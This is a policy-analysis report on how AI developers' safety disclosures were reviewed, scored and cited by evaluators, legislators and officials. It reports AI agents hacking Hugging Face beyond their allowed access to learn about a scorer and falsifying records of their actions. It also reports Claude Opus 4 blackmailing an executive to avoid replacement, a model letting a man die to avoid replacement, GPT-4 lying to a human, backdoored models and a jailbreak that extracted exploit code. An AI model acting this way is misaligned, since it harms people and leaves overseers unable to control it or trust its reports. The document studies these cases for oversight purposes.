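METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic responded with a substantially revised risk report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had focused on a single stage of training as the source of dangerous goals, when other stages could also produce them. The other was that the report should specify more clearly, ideally in testable form, what abilities sabotage requires. METR did not remove its objections about artificial scenarios and the staff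 survey.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, could veto its publication entirely. METR says the only redaction was the rewording of one minor point, and that it wants to end general vetoes in future. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared.

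METR's third review, in May, covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It again shared non-public materials with the reviewers. METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

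These reviews would not exist without the risk reports. Their only known effects are changes in Anthropic's own documents, and the reviews do not show that any government acted on them.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 29 July 2026, eight days after its first notice about the attack, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, another research group, would assess how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

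OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. It also gave them transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided a larger one of about 1,300. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that sent them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

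OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated on the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack, which press accounts had commonly described as an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning shows that they were mainly looking for information about the automated scorer, which they expected to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers they had.

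This explanation is more specific than the one in OpenAI's technical report, which states that agents inferred Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The two explanations are compatible, since some agents searched Hugging Face for useful material before the main attack began, but they point to somewhat different problems. If the agents had only wanted the answers, protecting those better might have been enough. An attempt to deceive the scorer raises the question of whether developers can trust the records they use to supervise their models.

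The investigators found falsified records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no sign that agents had successfully hidden anything larger, but they could not rule it out.

Wijk and colleagues also clarified that OpenAI set the period covered by their work as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they saw dated from 7 July or later, which explains why news outlets gave different dates. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps from 26 June to 6 July.

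OpenAI's own report covers more of the background and the company's response. For example, it discloses that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff linked it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not cover that decision. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe some of the instructions, which directed agents to use only a specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail.

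The two documents are only partly independent. OpenAI said the outside assessment informed its own analysis, while the investigators neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims. If the same point about the agents' behaviour appears in both documents, officials may not have two separate confirmations of it.

The findings also call for caution because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. They caught some of its errors and expect that they missed others. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting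 and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive findings.

### What the evaluators depended on

Published disclosures mattered most in deciding what METR examined. In its reviews of the risk reports, METR assessed Anthropic's claims one by one. Outsiders could ask about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI admitted it in July, but the investigators' questions had other sources. Of the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI, six closely resemble ones METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the other. AISI needed no disclosure to decide on its cyber tests, because it runs similar tests on many models.

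Most of the evaluators' findings came from evidence other than the developers' disclosures. AISI would have got the same results on "The Last Ones" if Anthropic had never published a system card. OpenAI's July notice did not contain the transcripts and messages that showed how many agents took part and why. METR's February review of the Opus 4.6 report is a partial exception. Some of its strongest criticisms came from reading Anthropic's documents closely, but METR also drew on its own tests and on private answers from the company.

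METR has since asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The August investigators could do neither with the internal model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and the agreed scope excluded how its behaviour arose in training.

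## Academic and civil-society studies of the documents

Most academics and campaign groups cannot question a developer or run its model, as METR and AISI could, so several have treated the published documents as data. They write a list of questions, search each company's documents for answers and convert the answers into scores, a method called coding. The scores let readers compare companies, which is hard to do from system cards because each developer writes them in its own way.

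### How the studies turn documents into scores

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on whether they had published particular pieces of information. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own answers. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled answers from websites, model cards, papers and filings with regulators. An AI agent built on Claude ran a parallel search, and the team checked its results.

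Two team members then separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. All 13 companies saw their draft scores, and on average they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.71 points at this stage, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, graded the promises in the frameworks of the 12 companies that the International AI Safety Report lists. Their 65 criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion that it does not mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments,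 such as "we will", score higher than tentative ones, such as "we may consider".

Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute a particular score. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi company G42.

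The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. The institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators depend on system cards and frameworks, and others on benchmark results, whistleblowing policies or news reports of harm. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best.

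The institute publishes its evidence and averages the experts' grades, but it keeps the individual grades confidential and lets each expert decide how to weight the indicators. A reader therefore can't trace a grade back to a passage in a system card. Some of the indicators are also debatable measures of safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

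A fourth study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), used a rubric to score companies on promises they had made to the US government starting in 2023. The government had not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept these promises. Many were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them.

### From a system card to a score

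Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Transparency Index, published its scoring of each company. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* uses a passage from the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in which Anthropic wrote that it had "contracted with Apollo Research to assess an early snapshot" for tendencies and abilities related to sabotage.

Indicator 50 concerns outside organisations that evaluated the model before release. To earn the point, a developer normally has to name them and disclose any payments and the terms of the work, such as who controls publication of the results. In the sample answer, METR decides whether to publish, shows the developer its results first and receives no money. The scorers grouped the passage about Apollo with others about the consultancy Deloitte, the US nuclear security agency and the American and British safety institutes. Anthropic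 had named the evaluators but not disclosed the terms, so it scored 0.

Indicator 51 covers which parties the developer contracted to evaluate risks. The scorers used the same passage about Apollo, again alongside others, and this time gave Anthropic a 1. That score looks generous, because the index's definition requires the developer to give statistics on all contracted parties, such as the number of non-profits and independent contractors. The quoted passages name several organisations, with no indication of whether the list is complete.

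The system card did not make clear whether Apollo was free to publish an unwelcome result, and the zero on indicator 50 reflects that. But a company that had named no evaluators and said nothing on the subject would also have scored 0.

The scoring report also contains what appear to be Anthropic's replies. On an indicator about basic properties of the model, the company argued that it should get the point, or that the question should be split, because it had published most of the information apart from the model's size and architecture, but the score stayed at 0. Another indicator requires companies to disclose the number of outside users with special access to the model. Anthropic replied that it was unclear what the number of early-access customers showed about how responsible the company was. The objection is reasonable if people read the index as a measure of safety, though Wan and colleagues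 present it as a measure of transparency.

### What the companies scored

In the Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. They published many test results but often gave little detail about their methods. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

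Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, because the average score fell from 58 in 2024. The comparison is weak because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, the team had deliberately made some indicators stricter, and the set of companies was different. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, but they were answering a different set of questions from the year before. Cases in which a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

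The scores for safety frameworks were lower still, ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, so a low score partly reflects the choice of benchmark. But they calculated that a company could reach 54% by adopting the best provision that any of the 12 already had on each criterion. No company scored more than 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

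No company scored higher than a C+ overall in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic averaged 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. The C is consistent with the other grades, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

| Company | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Grade for safety framework, Future of Life Institute | Score for safety framework, Stelling and colleagues |
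|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

The last two columns agree fairly well on the order, but they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. Citing both studies to show that frameworks are weak therefore partly counts the same analysis twice. The studies also cover different versions of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues graded the policy Anthropic had in May 2025, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

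The choice of documents can change the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say the results differ because AI Lab Watch also counted things like research and model cards, while they looked only at commitments in each company's framework, where Meta's wording was more explicit.

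OpenAI did much better in the study of White House commitments, where it came first with 83%. Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. Some of their lead may come from how much they publish, because researchers can only give credit for actions they can find. An official could accurately quote OpenAI's 83% to praise it or the 33% for its framework to criticise it, because the two scores measure different things.

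### What a score can establish

Coding is most reliable when it records what a company wrote and how the wording changed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Readers can check this by comparing the old and new versions. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final one. xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

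This kind of close reading helps anyone enforcing SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that it is often hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. If a developer says only that it "may consider" a pause, California's Attorney General would struggle to prove that it violated this commitment by not pausing. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, which would lower their scores under SaferAI's system.

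It is harder to establish what a company left out, because researchers can overlook a disclosure. The Transparency Index team measured how often this happened. On average, for each of the six companies that had not submitted answers, the AI agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators, and the team found information that the agent had missed on eight. Some of the omissions reported in other studies may also be disclosures that the researchers did not find.

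A company may also do something without reporting it. The Future of Life Institute states that no company conducts human uplift trials for the flagship models it assessed, but public documents and survey answers can only show that no company reported one. The omission still matters, given how much the International AI Safety Report relied on one such trial in assessing biological weapons.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic scored 0 on an indicator that requires developers to publish the code and prompts for all their risk tests. According to the replies in the scoring report, it withheld some because they contained dangerous information and because it did not want the tests to end up in training data. Publishing them might have made the tests less useful.

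None of the four studies can show that a company's statements are true. Anthropic got a point in the Stanford CRFM report for stating that it does not derive its Claude models from other frontier models. The scorers listed no public source for this claim and had no way to verify it. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Stelling and colleagues warn that they may overrate a company that makes detailed promises and then breaks them. xAI, for instance, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card.

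A high transparency score is not evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic earned a point for publishing the results of its risk tests, and would have earned it whatever the results were. One result was that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs in a test scenario.

Checklists can also miss whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, examined this in eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, without scoring them. Samadi tried to follow each company's reasoning from a test result to a threshold, then to the safeguards and the decision to release. Meta's report on Muse Spark did well in this respect because it described the risk before and after the company added safeguards. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI summarized its findings as an overall rating of "medium", and Samadi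 worries that readers will remember the label and forget the tests behind it.

Samadi published this study on a personal website, and it relies on one person's judgement, so it carries less weight than studies with several scorers and a published rubric. But a regulator deciding whether a release was justified would need to ask the same question, and could not answer it by adding up points.

### Whether anyone has used the studies

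At least one study seems to have reached an official audience. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of voluntary commitments, which appears to be the one about the White House, as its only source for the point that companies kept such promises inconsistently. The experts who wrote the update therefore relied on the study, though this is not a case of a government relying on it.

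Wan and colleagues write that the first edition of their index of developers' disclosures, from October 2023, contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and to the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. But this is the team's own account. A drafting record or a statement from the bill's sponsors that cited the index would be better evidence.

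Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some provisions of the EU's code of practice. This doesn't prove influence, since the resemblance could come from ideas about risk management that were already common in other industries. The law clearly did influence the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers summaries of relevant provisions in SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws and the EU code as background for their grading.

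The evidence that developers responded is stronger. For the 2024 Transparency Index, 14 companies submitted reports, each disclosing previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The index very probably prompted these disclosures, since the companies made them in documents written for it. Wan and colleagues add that companies set up internal processes for preparing the reports. The effect may not last, however. In 2025 the index team approached 23 companies, and only seven agreed to submit reports. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

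The Future of Life Institute has also obtained new information through its survey. OpenAI indicated that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This matters because a model can cause harm inside a company before the public has access to it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of its previous edition, called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond either, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

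It is harder to show that a developer rewrote a system card or framework because of a low score. Meta is a possible case, since it rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed framework. But the institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. A company facing fines would have had reason to do this regardless of its grade. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also weakened their promises to pause despite relatively good grades.

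Companies' own explanations could help settle such cases, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A large developer that changed its policy because of a low score could say so in the published justification that SB 53 now requires.

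## What legislatures have done with the disclosures

Unlike academics and campaigners, legislators can question a system card's developer on the record and turn what they learn into law. At two hearings in Washington, in June 2025 and June 2026, witnesses from an AI company and from a body funded by AI companies brought up developers' test results and chose which ones to mention. In California, legislative staff cited system cards directly in their case for SB 53.

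### The blackmail test in Congress

In June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which examines US competition with China, held a hearing on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, was one of the three witnesses. His prepared statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), described a test in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another system and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced.

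Clark added that the experiment was extreme, that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in real use, and that models from every major developer behaved similarly when tested. He did not mention the 84% rate that Anthropic's system card gave for one scenario, so members who heard only "in some scenarios" could have thought the behaviour was rarer than it was.

Clark cited the test in asking Congress to fund CAISI to look for this kind of behaviour. He also used it to ask Congress for tighter export controls on advanced chips, arguing that the United States could manage such risks at home but not in China. The test supports the funding request much better than the request for export controls. It showed that a developer could find dangerous behaviour by looking for it, but it involved an American model and provided no evidence about Chinese ones.

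Representative Neal Dunn returned to the test during questions, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He quoted a description from Clark's newsletter but wasn't sure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude. He noted that the model had made no apparent effort to check the damaging information before using it. He found it disturbing that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and asked Clark whether he should be worried and, if not, why not.

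Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with CAISI, so Americans would hear about such behaviour in American models but not in Chinese ones. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that Anthropic's research had shown that people can build such hidden behaviour into a model, and that checking a single model for it would take one of the company's teams a month. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

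His doubt was reasonable, because publishing a test result tells people that a problem exists but doesn't show that anyone has fixed it. Clark's answer was a good argument for continuing to publish, but a weaker argument that people needn't worry.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up a different Anthropic experiment, which the company had published the week before, separately from the system card. In it, a model called Alex let a man called Kyle die when Kyle planned to replace it. Clark confirmed this but added that Anthropic had put the model in extreme circumstances.

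Krishnamoorthi used material other than safety disclosures to support the bills he discussed. He and the chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill that day to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. To make the case for it, he displayed DeepSeek's privacy policy, which states that the Chinese company stores users' information in China. His staff had also run a test in which DeepSeek wrote a blog post promoting anorexia and Claude refused. He was also working on a bill to require very advanced AI to be aligned with human values. Before announcing it, he played a clip from *The Matrix* and cited a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker.

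The blackmail test was cited in this hearing and prompted a pointed question from Dunn, but nothing in that exchange connects it to a bill or a vote. Members were also debating whether to block state AI laws, with a vote due that week. Representatives Darin LaHood and Seth Moulton both asked witnesses about this without mentioning the test.

### Anthropic's written answers

Members can send witnesses further questions after a hearing. In September, Clark (2025) replied to Moulton and Representative Haley Stevens in *Questions for the Record*. Neither member had asked about the blackmail test, and Clark did not mention it.

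The answers link twice to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months before Claude Opus 4. Both links appear beside a statement that Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI test its models before and after release, so the card seems to serve as evidence that the government already tested Anthropic's models. This is also a citation, but a weak one, because Clark had already told the committee about the agreement in his June statement.

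Stevens made more use of the results of Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's R1 model. She wrote that R1 answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal, whereas US models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Anthropic's figures do not support that contrast. On 24 expert-level questions about making biological weapons, an updated R1 refused four, and the two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Claude refused far more often than R1 but still answered about half of the questions. Clark repeated the figures in his reply without pointing out that they contradicted her claim.

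This exchange shows a risk of getting evidence from a company about its competitor. Anthropic had chosen the tests, run them and presented the results, and a member then remembered them as more favourable to Anthropic than they were. Clark acknowledged in writing that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create materially new national security risks, and that Anthropic's expertise in national security was limited compared with the government's. He also held it against DeepSeek that it had not published a policy committing it to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

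### The Mythos Preview system card

A year later, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Chris Meserole testified for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a footnote, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) cites pages 48 and 49 of the Mythos Preview system card for the claim that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench. CyBench is a set of exercises that measures how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws without help.

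Meserole used this result to argue that the latest models were impressive but "on trend", and should not have surprised anyone. He also cited a forecast that researchers made in early 2025, which predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of that year scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos.

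The CyBench result gives Meserole's argument little support. Once a model completes every task, the test cannot measure any further ability, so a perfect score is consistent with both a steady trend and a sudden jump. Other evidence, such as AISI's finding that the model exceeded earlier trends for cyber tasks, was evidence against a steady trend. Meserole could still be right about progress over several years, but his testimony did not indicate that the question was open.

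No member mentioned the card or CyBench at the hearing, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Meserole also left both out of his spoken statement, so the card appeared only in a footnote to a written submission.

Members did discuss Mythos itself. The chairman, Andy Ogles, said that its developer, Anthropic, had judged the most advanced model too dangerous to release and had shared it with about 50 large companies. Representative Seth Magaziner said the country was fortunate that Anthropic "did the right thing", and asked what would have happened if the company had sold the model to the highest bidder. Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government access to new models, and Magaziner asked whether such vetting should be compulsory. He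 was clearly responding to Anthropic's decision, but the evidence he cited came from private meetings in which large financial institutions had told him that Mythos helped them find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities.

Another witness relied more heavily on Anthropic's data. Jack Cable, who runs a company that secures AI-written code, told members that developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos and disclosed. He concluded that patching alone could not solve the problem, and that Congress should fund a multi-billion-dollar effort to rebuild important open-source software. Some of the vulnerabilities may have been too recent for anyone to have fixed, and Cable's company sells the kind of prevention he recommended. His argument still depended partly on Anthropic's figure, though this was reliance by a witness rather than a legislator. No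 member questioned the figure or asked where it came from.

### How system cards entered the case for SB 53

California's legislature used the disclosures more directly. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

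The group published its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report used system cards to argue that the risks had grown since the March draft. It quoted the February card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. It also cited OpenAI's April card for o3 and o4-mini, which described the company's models as on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. The report had other evidence, but it relied on the developers for much of its case that the danger had increased within a few months.

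Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the group's recommendations. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then wrote two analyses of the bill for members, *SB 53* (2025) of 16 July and *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September. The July analysis includes a statement by Wiener citing the experts' finding of growing evidence for severe harm, including from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Evidence from system cards thus became part of the public case for the bill, though Wiener named the expert report and not the cards.

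The staff also cited two system cards themselves, in a passage on whether AI systems might escape human control. They gave four examples, the first from OpenAI's card for GPT-4. During testing, that model tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and claimed to have impaired vision when asked if it was a robot. The next two came from a research paper and a news article. The last was the Claude blackmail test, which the staff called "an even more troubling case", citing page 27 of Anthropic's card.

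In July, the staff wrote that the model in that test "blackmailed the engineer". By September, they had changed this to "indicated an intent to blackmail" the engineer, which makes it clearer that there was no real victim. In both versions, they say that researchers observed all these behaviours in experiments and that experts disagree considerably about the risk.

On biological weapons, the staff cited no system cards, only a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the staff had consulted about the blackmail test, contained the uplift trial that the International AI Safety Report later relied on. That trial would have been more direct evidence about recent models than the exercise.

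Both analyses also quote the first International AI Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, so the series had reached the committee before SB 53 passed.

The staff also used the voluntary system cards to show why the bill should set legal minimums for disclosure. They wrote that the cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which could make some models look safer than others when their developers had only described them differently. They quoted the expert group's comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. The experts argued that AI companies know the most about their own models, and that policymakers need access to that knowledge.

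Probably no card was decisive. The bill already covered models that evade their developer's control before the July analysis, so the staff's citations cannot be the reason for that provision. Without the two cards, the staff would still have had the other two examples and the International AI Safety Report. The expert group had more influence on the text. In July, the committee adopted amendments that the staff described as additional recommendations from the group's report, such as requirements that developers state their capability thresholds and, from 2030, undergo annual audits. But the group also drew on the history of other industries and on independent research, and would probably have recommended more transparency even without the cards.

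### What the legislature removed

Lawmakers addressed opponents' concerns by dropping the audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the September analysis. By then Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further amendments.

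Some of the changes reduced what outsiders can learn. The July text would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Under the final law, the state receives only confidential summaries. The July text would also have required developers to disclose how much access they gave outside testers before release, whether the testers were independent, and what limits they placed on what the testers could tell the public. Anthropic's system card lacked similar information when it scored zero on one indicator in the Transparency Index. The final law requires developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

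Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The attack on Hugging Face fell below the final threshold, according to the Office of Emergency Services, but it might well have met the one in the July 2025 text. The July text covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", whereas the final law requires death or bodily injury. The July text also covered any model that deceived its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception, without requiring proof that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Investigators later found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their actions.

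Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that it had nothing to report, though it could still have disputed whether it had lost control of the models in the legal sense, or whether small falsifications counted. The legislature had used developers' disclosures to help justify the law, then weakened the part that would have required a disclosure like OpenAI's.

### When the model card was late

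In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind objecting to its delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released the model in March but did not publish the card until weeks later. In the letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, the parliamentarians cited the delay as evidence that Google had broken the safety and transparency commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments.

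The parliamentarians could make this complaint without understanding any test results, because they only had to compare two dates. If Google had published the card on time, the letter would have had no subject. The signatories were acting as individuals, and Parliament itself took no decision. Because the Seoul commitments were voluntary, the letter could embarrass Google but not compel it to act.

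If a large developer released a new frontier model today and published its safety results weeks later, it would violate SB 53, and California's Attorney General could use the release and publication dates as evidence.

### After the breaches of July 2026

OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports in July 2026 led to demands for hearings that month and in August. As with inquiries, a demand for a hearing on Anthropic's breaches would have depended more on the company's report than a demand for one on the Hugging Face attack, which was already public when OpenAI came forward.

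Legislators can put a company's explanation on the record at a hearing, but a hearing gives them no power to suspend a model. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model on the basis of a written finding, which goes well beyond the financial penalties in SB 53. If the government published the finding, outsiders could check what evidence it relied on and whether the suspension would have been justified without the developer's documents.

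## Executive decisions about particular models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch, which led Anthropic to withdraw both worldwide. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time that the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The department did not publish a written finding of the kind that the FRONTIER Act would require.

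### The order of 12 June

The two models have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June, with filters against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters, to a small number of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", part of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. The law firm Steptoe, relying on Axios's reporting, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm, although it also develops its own models.

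*Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026), citing Axios, reports that officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had already completed pre-release testing with the government and received its approval to deploy Fable 5.

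The department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, according to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026). These rules restrict sending goods, software and technical data abroad without a licence. They also treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to foreign users everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

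### Anthropic's objection

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. After reviewing a report it believed was the basis for the order, the company argued that other public models could do the same things. Applying this standard to every developer, it wrote, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

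Anthropic later tested its claim about other models and reported on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, the order withheld from attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

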